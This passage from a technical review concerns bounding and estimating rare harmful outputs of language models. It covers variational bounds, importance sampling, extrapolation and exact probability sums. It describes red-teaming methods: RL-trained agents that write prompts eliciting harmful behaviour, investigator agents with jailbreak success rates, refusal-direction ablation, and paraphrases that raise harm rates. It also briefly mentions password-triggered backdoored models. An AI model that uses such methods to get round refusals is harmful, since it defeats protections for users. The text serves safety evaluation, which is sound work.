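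Recent work on frontier models shows how small a probability these bounds can reach. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, wanted to know how likely a model is to come up with the central idea of a research paper that it has not seen. The model asks itself multiple-choice questions, such as what field the idea belongs to, and gives a probability to each answer. In a guided run, a second model that has read a summary of the paper picks the answers. An answer with probability a costs −log₂ a bits, and a further charge applies if the judge accepts the final idea only some of the time. If the total cost is K bits, then

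probability of success without guidance ≥ average of 2^(−K) ≥ 2^(−average of K).

The guide serves as the proposal distribution, and the second inequality again follows from Jensen's inequality. The model's output includes the answer probabilities, so the method works on commercial models that do not expose their token probabilities.

On 87 papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits per paper, which gives a lower bound of about 10⁻²¹ on the probability of the target output. A probability that small is far too low for repeated sampling to detect. A system that first picks one of three models at random needed a median of 55.8 bits, which makes the bound about 18,000 times higher. Wen and colleagues warn against concluding that these bit counts must fall a great deal before a model can produce good ideas unaided, since a model can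 write high-quality text even when any particular text would take thousands of bits to specify. Likewise, a lower bound of 10⁻²¹ for one specific dangerous design does not limit the total probability of all the designs that would work.

### Searching for prompts with a lower bound

Testers can also use variational bounds to search for prompts that cause harm. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed the propensity bound (PRBO) for this purpose in its 2025 paper *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. In a summary on *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the lab describes PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

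The ELBO extends to graded judgements of this kind. If the judge gives each output y a score s(y) between 0 and 1, and p(y | x) is the target model's probability of y in reply to the prompt x, then

log (average score of the replies to x) ≥ average under q of [log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y)].

If the judge scores every output either 0 or 1, log s(y) is zero for every harmful output, and the formula reduces to the one above. If A scores 0.5 and B scores 1, the toy model's average score is 0.0125, and a proposal that always produces A gives a lower bound of 0.0075.

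Transluce used reinforcement learning, guided by PRBO, to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. Successes are extremely rare at the start of such training. If the reward were the number of successes in a small sample, a prompt that works once in a million replies would almost always score zero, and a prompt ten times more effective usually would too. A variational reward can distinguish the two, because the proposal writes examples of the behaviour directly and the target model only has to assign them probabilities. A tenfold increase in those probabilities adds 2.3 to the reward.

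The lab tested Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are open-weight models whose token probabilities anyone can compute. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Each discovery sets a lower bound on the probability of harm for the worst prompt. Its effect on the average probability across all queries depends on how common the prompt is. A prompt that causes harm at least 10% of the time and makes up one in a billion queries adds at least 10⁻¹⁰ to the average.

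Researchers at Transluce and several universities had earlier built "investigator agents", models trained to take a desired response and write a prompt that would produce it (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*). They first trained the investigator on ordinary pairs of prompts and responses, giving it the response and having it predict the prompt, then rewarded it for prompts that made the desired response more likely. The investigator tended to rely on a single strategy, such as asking the target model to repeat the text, so later rounds of training penalised the strategies used in earlier ones.

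The training objective adds a reward for varied prompts and a penalty for unnatural ones. If both terms have a weight of 1, the objective is an evidence lower bound (ELBO) with the prompt as the latent variable. It is then a lower bound on the log probability of the response when prompts are drawn from the target model's own distribution of text. One experiment used weights of 0.6 and 0.1, which make the objective at least as large as the ELBO and possibly larger than the true log probability. The objective is still useful for finding prompts, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

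Given 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, the investigators succeeded on all of them against Llama 3.1 8B. The same prompts succeeded on 28% of the requests against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their grader produced some false positives.

Such errors are more dangerous in a search than in random sampling, because a search favours the replies that trigger them. *WeirdChat*, a follow-up at Transluce by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six newer open-weight models. Its first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the paper reports that automated searches often exploit gaps of this kind. A judge that wrongly flags one in a million ordinary replies could be wrong about nearly all the replies a search finds, and the lower bound would then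 apply to the judge's mistakes rather than to harmful replies. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts and revised the judge's instructions until it consistently agreed with the reviewers. They then estimated how often each behaviour occurs by drawing many new replies from the target model, and found rates from 1% to nearly 100%.

### The chi-square upper bound

Some variational formulas do bound P(H) from above. Dieng and colleagues derive one from the fact that the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares. If q can produce every output in H, then

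P(H) ≤ √(average under q of [p(y)/q(y)]²),

where any harmless output counts as zero. The right-hand side equals P(H) × √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence from q to p_H, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The upper bound is therefore exact for the ideal proposal, like the ELBO. For an even split over A and B, the weights are 0.03 and 0.01, and their mean square is 0.0005. The bound is the square root of this, 0.0224, so together with the ELBO it places P(H) between 0.0173 and 0.0224.

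The estimated bound can be too low when the proposal rarely produces an output that the target model produces more often. Suppose the proposal writes B once in a million draws and A the rest of the time. B's weight is 0.005/0.000001, or 5,000. The square of that weight is 25 million, which contributes 25 to the average, so the true bound is about 5 and is vacuous. But testers who draw 1,000 samples have a 99.9% chance of never seeing B. If they don't see it, they will report an upper bound of 0.015, which is below the true harm probability.

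| Proposal | ELBO lower bound | True chi-square bound | Usual result from 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.015 | Infinite | 0.015 |
| A, with a one-in-a-million chance of B | 0.015 | About 5 | 0.015 |
| A and B equally often | 0.0173 | 0.0224 | About 0.0224 |
| A three times as often as B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first two rows, the reported upper bound is actually the lower bound. The problem isn't visible in the samples, because every weight is identical and the figure looks stable. If B came up once among the 1,000 draws, the reported bound would jump from 0.015 to 158.

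Dieng and colleagues note that a sampled version of their formula may not be an upper bound, whereas a sampled ELBO remains a lower bound on average, as the 20-draw example shows. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) also notes that sampling gives a lower bound on the chi-square bound. During training, Dieng and colleagues avoid the bias by working with the mean square, whose sample average is unbiased. This helps with training but not with certification, because the average can still be far too low. In the example, it comes out at 0.000225 in 99.9% of runs, when the true value is 25. They tested their method on statistical models such as probit regression, where a smooth distribution can cover all the plausible values, but nobody has a comparable guarantee that a proposal covers every harmful text.

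One fix is to draw half the samples from the target model and half from the proposal. No weight can then exceed 2, because the mixture is at least half as likely as the target model to produce any output. With the proposal that nearly always misses B, this lowers the true bound from 5 to 0.10, and B appears in about one draw in 400. However, nearly every B now comes from the target model's half of the draws. If B's probability were one in a million instead of 0.005, and the proposal never produced it, B would appear about once in two million draws, half as often as in ordinary sampling.

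### Bounds from both directions

Another upper bound comes from reversing the roles of the two distributions. Instead of averaging the log weights over outputs from the proposal, average them over harmful outputs from the target model:

log P(H) ≤ average under p_H of [log p(y) − log q(y)].

The gap is now KL(p_H‖q), which is large if q gives little probability to something the target model does. The bound is 0.0228 for the even split in the toy model.

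Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, developed this idea for statistical models. They obtain lower bounds by running a sampling algorithm forwards, and upper bounds by running it in reverse from an exact sample. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their algorithm extends K partial replies one token at a time. It uses a learned predictor to drop those that seem unlikely to end up in the target set and copy those that seem likely to. For the upper bound, they include an exact sample among the K replies and never drop it. Both bounds approach the true value as K grows.

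An exact sample here means a harmful output drawn with the target model's own relative frequencies, three As for every B. Given one, a guarantee is surprisingly easy to get. The average of q(y)/p(y) over such outputs is at most 1/P(H), so by Markov's inequality

P(H) < 20 × p(y)/q(y)

with at least 95% confidence, from a single exact sample y. Even the proposal that almost never writes B gives a valid bound here. If the exact sample is A, which happens three times in four, the bound is 20 × 0.015 = 0.30. Without the factor of 20, it would be 0.015, and false.

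The exact sample is hard to get. Harmful replies from jailbreaks or other models do not qualify, because they may leave out kinds of harm that the target model produces on this prompt. Sampling from the target model until the judge flags a reply is sure to work, but it takes 1/P(H) draws on average. If P(H) is one in a million, that means a million draws, and the testers could use the same data to calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

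Grosse and colleagues avoid this problem by using simulated data. They draw the hidden values first and generate the data from them, so the hidden values are an exact sample given those data. Zhao and colleagues do the same in their 15-token test. They have the model generate 25 tokens and treat the last ten as the given continuation, which makes the first 15 an exact sample of what could have preceded it. Safety testers can't use this method for a harm they have specified in advance, because the continuation is whatever the model happens to generate.

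Zhao and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the toxic-story test, which required a classifier probability above 99%. They got their exact samples by rejection sampling, which they say can take hundreds of thousands of draws. Lower-bound estimates that used the unmodified model as the proposal generally contained no toxic story. With a learned proposal, the upper and lower bounds nearly met after far fewer draws. The method can therefore be more precise than counting. If testers find one harmful reply in n samples, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, so its ends differ by a factor of about 220. An exact sample combined with a good proposal can narrow that range considerably, but the method does not help with a harm so rare that nobody has yet drawn an example.

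### Bounding harm through harmless outputs

The ELBO holds for any set of outputs, so testers can apply it to the harmless ones. Let q be a proposal that produces only harmless outputs. The ELBO for the harmless set is then −KL(q‖p), where p is the target model's full distribution. The probability of a harmless output is therefore at least exp(−KL(q‖p)), and

P(H) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(q‖p)).

The variational bound is a true upper bound on the probability of harm, and a better proposal lowers it. In the toy model, a proposal that always writes the harmless output has a divergence of log(1/0.98), which gives a bound of exactly 0.02. The bound is almost equal to the divergence when the divergence is small, so certifying a harm probability of one in a million requires a divergence of about one in a million or less.

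The bound is guaranteed to hold only if q never produces harmful outputs. If a tester used the target model itself as q, the divergence would be zero and the formula would give a harm probability of zero, even if the model were harmful. Certifying that a flexible language model q never writes anything harmful is at least as hard as bounding the target model's harm probability directly.

Making q harmless by construction creates a different difficulty. If q is the target model with a filter that rejects whatever the judge flags, it is the ideal proposal and is certainly harmless by the judge's standards. But its probabilities are q(y) = p(y)/(1 − P(H)), so calculating them, or the divergence, requires already knowing P(H). Alternatively, q could choose from a fixed list of vetted replies. Its probabilities are then known, but a language model can word the same answer in so many ways that the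 list may cover little of the target model's probability. If the vetted replies have a total probability of one in 100,000 under the target model, the upper bound on harm is at least 0.99999. Methods that directly add up the probabilities of known harmless outputs have the same problem with unresolved mass.

Testers also have to know the divergence very precisely, and they would normally estimate it from samples. If log q(y) − log p(y) typically varies by 0.1 from one reply to the next, reducing the standard error to one in a million takes 10 billion samples. Counting harmful replies directly would give a bound of that size after about 3 million samples with none.

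The factor of 20 doesn't help here either. Dividing a lower bound on harm by 20 loses little when the harm probability could be anywhere between 10⁻²¹ and 1, but dividing a lower bound on harmlessness by 20 makes it nearly useless. In the toy model, the lower bound on harmlessness falls from 0.98 to 0.049, so the upper bound on harm rises from 0.02 to 0.951.

### Models whose own probabilities are only bounds

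All these formulas use p(y), which an ordinary language model gives exactly but some other models don't. A variational autoencoder generates an output from hidden random values, and the output's probability is a sum over all the hidden values that could have produced it. Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and fill it in or correct it over many steps. An enormous number of paths can lead to the same final text, and its probability is the sum over all of them. For such models, developers usually compute an ELBO for each output, so the published "likelihood" is itself a lower bound.

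If the ELBO of a harmful text y is L(y), the text's probability is at least e^(L(y)) and may be much higher. Suppose the toy model can reach output A by two paths, with probabilities 0.010 and 0.005. Counting only the first path gives 0.010, but the true probability is 0.015. A low figure for a harmful text may therefore mean that the calculation missed most of the ways to produce it. The ELBO alone can't support certificates like those of Emde and colleagues, because they require an upper limit on the probability of each forbidden output, which would have to come from another method.

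Lower bounds on harm stay valid when the ELBO L(y) replaces log p(y), since the substitution can only lower them. The chi-square and two-sided upper bounds fail because they need weights that are not too small. The complement bound stays valid because understating the probability of harmless outputs can only raise the upper bound on harm. Suppose the ELBOs in the toy model give probabilities of at least 0.90 for the harmless output, 0.010 for A and 0.003 for B. P(H) then lies between 0.013 and 0.10. But even if the proposal is otherwise perfect, an average shortfall of 0.1 in the log probability of harmless outputs keeps the upper bound above 0.095. Counting still works for these models because it doesn't use likelihoods.

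## Estimating rare harm by reweighted sampling and extrapolation

The variational methods use a proposal distribution to prove that harm has at least a certain probability. Importance sampling uses the same proposal to estimate the probability itself. A few hundred samples can give an estimate that would otherwise take millions, but turning it into an upper bound requires at least as many samples as plain counting.

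### Importance sampling step by step

To estimate the harm probability P(H) for one prompt, testers

1. draw k replies from the proposal distribution q,
2. have the judge label each reply,
3. give each harmful reply y its importance weight, p(y)/q(y), and each harmless reply a zero,
4. average the k numbers.

If the proposal is a thousand times more likely than the target model to generate a reply, that reply gets a weight of one thousandth. This weighting cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can generate every harmful reply that the target model can.

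Suppose the harm probability is one in 10,000, and the proposal produces the same harmful replies in the same proportions but 5,000 times as often. Half of its replies are then harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 draws, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The estimate is typically off by about 4.5%, and plain sampling would need about 5 million replies to be as precise.

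Real proposals raise the probability of some harmful replies more than others. If a proposal produces some harmful replies 50,000 times as often as the target model and others only ten times as often, the weights range from 0.00002 to 0.1. A few replies with large weights then dominate the average, and the estimate varies widely depending on how many of them are sampled.

### Estimates for five safety-trained models

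Angell and colleagues build their proposals by altering the target model. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through it and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The "refusal direction" is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and subtracting part of it while the model writes makes the model refuse less. Subtracting more produces more harmful replies, but they resemble the target model's own replies less, so the importance weights vary more.

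Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the altered model's token probabilities with the original's at every step. The other switches to the original model after the first few tokens, so only those tokens affect the weight. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and then applied them to all the requests.

The test set was 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. The researchers first measured how much a standard test misses. They compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives each request a single fixed reply, with drawing 10,000 random replies to each request at temperature 1.

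| Model | Requests answered harmfully under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even for a model that gave only harmless replies. Olmo's result suggests that the real error rate is lower. If false alarms were as common on Llama-3.1-8B as on Olmo, they could explain at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

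Importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 samples from the proposal generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), and its advantage was greater when the behaviour was rarer. These tests used only 20 leading questions for each trait.

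The main comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm, so it tests the method for probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 and above and gives little evidence of its accuracy below that. Importance sampling in this form also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend it to long conversations and to models that reason before answering, but they tested neither extension. In both cases, the importance weight would be a product over many more tokens, which tends to make it more variable.

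### How much rewording matters

A bound for one prompt does not cover paraphrases of it, and the same experiments show how much this can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request that were not meant to trick the target model. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests.

One request was for ways to demean somebody because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated harm probability was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful paraphrase, which is 300 million times higher. Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. For a request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, Phi-4's estimate rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28.

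Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, so the researchers also checked with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 replies to each of 100 requests. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 11% for the original wording to 61% for the worst paraphrase with Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% with Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B. The sensitivity to wording is therefore real, but the factor of 300 million depends on an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

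For the request about gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 0.14 with one paraphrase. The true probability for the original wording can't be zero, because the model gives every possible text some probability. The estimate was zero only because the samples contained no reply that counted.

### Why an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

An unbiased estimate does give a lower bound. By the same use of Markov's inequality as in the previous section, if an estimate Z is never negative and its average is P(H), then

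P(H) > δ × Z with confidence at least 1 − δ.

For Phi-4's paraphrase, with Z = 1.5 × 10⁻³ and δ = 5%, the lower bound is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. Since the paraphrase was the worst of 25, a careful tester would use δ/25 for each estimate, which reduces the bound to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

An unbiased estimate does not give a similar upper bound. It can be zero in almost every run even when the true value is positive, and multiplying zero by 20 or any larger factor still gives zero.

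Like the sampled chi-square bound, an estimate can be wrong without looking suspicious. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with blunt harmful instructions once in a million replies, and with the same instructions inside a story once in a thousand. The testers sample from a proposal, an altered model that usually complies bluntly and hardly ever tells stories.

| Kind of harmful reply | Probability under the target model | Probability under the proposal | Importance weight |
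|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt instructions | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instructions inside a story | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |

With 1,000 draws, the testers have a 99.999% chance of seeing no stories. In that case, they see about 500 blunt replies with identical weights and report a harm probability of one in a million, with a typical error of 3%. This estimate is a thousand times too low, but repeating the experiment gives nearly the same answer. In the rare run that does include a story, the estimate is about 100, which is impossible for a probability. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes average to the correct figure. Drawing 3,000 plain samples from the target model would have given a 95% chance of including at least one story.

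Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL(p_H‖q)) samples, where p_H is the target model's own distribution over harmful replies. In the example this is about 100 million. The testers can't calculate this number in advance, because the divergence depends on the harmful replies they have not found.

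With too few samples, the estimate is usually too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates an inequality from the same work that limits the chance of the estimate approaching or exceeding the true value when the sample is too small. With 1,000 draws in the example, the estimate has at most about a 0.5% chance of reaching even half the true value.

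Engineers who simulate rare crashes know this problem well. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses a rare event with two important regions, where the proposal distribution concentrates on only one. All the samples land near that region, the measured error looks small, and the estimate settles at a value that can be far too low. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, add that standard diagnostic checks can fail to reveal the error. A second algorithm may not reveal it either. Grosse and colleagues mention a case in which seemingly very different algorithms gave nearly the same value with high confidence, but that value was far from the truth.

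A tiny importance-sampling estimate cannot lower an upper bound obtained by counting. If 10,000 plain samples from a prompt contain no harm, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The bound stays the same even if importance sampling gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for that prompt.

### When an upper bound can be rescued

Testers can recover an upper bound by taking some of their samples from the target model, as in the half-and-half mixture of the previous section. More generally, they use the target model for each reply with probability α and the proposal otherwise. The whole reply comes from whichever they chose. The combined distribution is

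m(y) = α × p(y) + (1 − α) × q(y) ≥ α × p(y),

so no importance weight p(y)/m(y) can exceed 1/α. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling, and *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) traces it to work by Hesterberg in 1988.

The cap on the weights makes a valid upper bound possible, because a hidden kind of harm can no longer have an enormous weight and almost no chance of appearing. Every draw is harmful with probability at least α × P(H). If k draws contain no harm, then with 95% confidence

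P(H) ≤ 3 / (α × k).

This bound is 1/α times the bound from k plain samples. For an upper bound of one in a million, plain sampling needs 3 million clean samples, a mixture with α = 0.5 needs 6 million, and one with α = 0.1 needs 30 million.

If some draws are harmful, testers can apply standard inequalities for averages of bounded quantities, but the factor of 1/α remains in the worst case. A kind of harm that the proposal never produces can appear only in the target model's share of the draws. To rule out a harm of this kind that the target model produces with probability u, testers need about 3/(α × u) draws, however precisely they have measured the other kinds.

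*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) finds the same tension in the variance of the estimate. Its variance bound for defensive sampling is best at α = 1, where the method becomes plain sampling. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by relying on a good proposal, but an upper bound has to hold even if the proposal is poor.

Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities at every token, so each token's weight is at most 1/α and the weight of a T-token reply is at most α^(−T). For 128 tokens, this limit is about 3 × 10³⁸ at α = 0.5 and about 720,000 at α = 0.9. Weights near the limit may never occur, but a guaranteed bound must allow for them. Switching to the target model early lowers the limit, because the later tokens then have a weight of 1. With α = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, the limit is 2⁵ = 32, and the worst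 case needs 32 times as many samples as counting.

Arief and colleagues learn a larger set that is certain to contain the dangerous set, then estimate the larger set's probability, which is an upper bound on the probability of the dangerous set. Their method is for driving simulations in which danger increases with each variable. If a car crashes at one combination of braking distance and speed, it also crashes at every worse combination, so a classifier can mark a boundary that leaves out no crashes. If the classifier is poor, the bound is loose but still correct. Text has no comparable scale on which every reply beyond a certain point is harmful and every reply before it is safe. Applying the method to language models would therefore require a proof that the larger set includes every harmful reply.

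### Rare outputs over random prompts

Importance sampling over replies needs at least one harmful reply to reweight. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wanted methods that could work even if nobody can find one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out a simplified version of the problem, called low-probability estimation. The model decodes greedily, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The task is to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model output one particular token.

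They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or scraps of code. They drew every prompt token independently. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

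| Method | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | Makes prompt tokens that favour the target output more common, then reweights | Finding prompts that produce the output, with each token acting separately |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | Changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk towards the target output, then reweights | Finding prompts that produce the output |
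| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines parts from different prompts | Independence of the two parts |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score | The bell curve remaining accurate far from the data |

Quadratic Logit Decomposition is named for the number of artificial activations it can form, which grows with the square of the number of prompts. With 65,000 prompts it can form about 4.3 billion, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

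Both kinds of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than a constant guess. The random walk did best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why the group still preferred methods based on activations. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling estimates that code's probability as zero, but treating the codes as random gives the right probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. The same difficulty would arise with a model that behaves well until it sees a secret password. ARC hopes to detect such a model by estimating how often catastrophic behaviour occurs over a prompt distribution wide enough to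 give every possible input some probability.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same tests and found a weakness in the scoring. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. A developer testing a real model could not fit the formula, because the true probabilities would be unknown. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens.

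Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to the method's assumption that two parts of an activation are independent, which can be false even when the parts are uncorrelated.

One proposed method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies those it kept and changes the copies at random, without letting them fall below the level already reached. If a tenth of the population is kept at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The changes follow a smooth distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate depends on how well that distribution describes extreme cases.

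The best method depended on how heavily the loss function penalised each kind of error. When it penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do best because it tends to overestimate. The Itakura–Saito loss, for instance, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

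A tendency to guess high in small models does not guarantee an upper bound for any single output. Parulekar and Liu state that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also uncertain, because an output with a probability of one in a billion is expected only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

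### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, also starts with an altered model that refuses less and often complies with harmful requests. It blends this model's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities) with those of the original model, rather than reweighting anything. Testers measure how often several blends comply, fit a straight line to the logarithm of those rates against the original model's share of the blend, and extend the line to 100% to estimate the original model's rate.

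Suppose the blends comply 10% of the time when the original model's share is 50%, 1% at a 60% share and 0.1% at a 70% share. Compliance falls tenfold with each additional ten points, so extending this trend to a 100% share gives a predicted rate of one in a million for the original model. Estimating the trend takes a few thousand samples, whereas observing the original model's rate directly would take millions.

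Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. It did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk with fewer replies, but not that its predicted probabilities are accurate to within any particular factor.

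The prediction depends on the line staying straight all the way to the original model, which is an observed but unproven pattern. The prediction would fail in the story example. The altered model complies bluntly, so the blends that comply often enough to measure also comply bluntly. Extrapolating from their rates would give about one in a million, the probability of a blunt reply from the original model, and would miss the stories, which are a thousand times more common.

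### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large collection will be, which the methods for a single prompt don't do. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They measure each test prompt's harm probability p and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). If the distribution of scores has a Gumbel tail, a common type, the score that one prompt in n exceeds rises linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

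Equivalently, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will have a harm probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%.

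The main experiments tested Claude models from 2024 on 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An upper bound with 95% confidence may be too low in at most 5% of cases, so these forecasts are useful for planning but fall well short of certified bounds.

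Most of these results are for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, because that takes little compute to calculate. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so this understates the total probability that it gives them. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues counted any reply that contained a key term, and the forecasts remained accurate. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could estimate the harm probabilities with less compute.

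The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten riskiest test prompts already follow the pattern of the far tail. The first assumption excludes attackers who adapt to the model. The second can fail without any sign in the test results. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always defeats the model's refusals. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect it, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including it. The experiments also test extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries covers six.

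Angell and colleagues tried a forecast that assumes no particular shape for the tail. If a share F of prompts has a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and reliably predicted the risk for the rest. However, a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides, which makes the test easier than predicting new requests. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any threshold that no tested prompt exceeds, so it can't account for worse prompts.

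Without any assumption about the tail, the 3/n rule guarantees with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the distribution is riskier than the worst of 1,000 independently drawn prompts. It doesn't limit how much riskier those prompts are. In a service with a million queries a day, up to about 3,000 could be riskier than anything in the test, and each of them could have a harm probability of 1.

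## Bounds computed exactly from the model's output probabilities

Reweighted estimates and forecasts can be wrong because of replies that nobody has sampled. Testers who can read the model's token probabilities can avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of the replies they have examined and treating the rest as unknown. The resulting bounds have no statistical error and need no assumption about the unexamined replies.

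### Adding up the branches

Each point in the tree of possible replies is an opening, the first few tokens of a reply. Its probability is the total probability of all replies that begin that way. Expanding an opening means running the model on it once, which divides its probability among the possible next tokens without losing any or counting any twice. At every stage, the harm probability therefore lies between the total probability of replies found harmful and that total plus the probability of replies not yet resolved.

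Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that is asked for a command to list the files in a folder. The judge flags any reply that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the location of the password file. The first run of the model gives six branches. The most likely is `ls`, with a probability of 0.60, followed by `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` with 0.05 each, and an empty reply with 0.03. A reply that contains a forbidden command is flagged whatever follows, so the testers can count `rm` and `chmod` as harmful immediately. They then work through the unresolved branches, starting with the most likely, until none has a probability above 0.08.

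| Model run | Opening expanded | Replies judged | Harm at least | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the reply | `rm…` (0.12) and `chmod…` (0.05), harmful | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 | `ls` (0.60) | None | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` (0.36) | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18), harmless | 0.17 | 0.52 |
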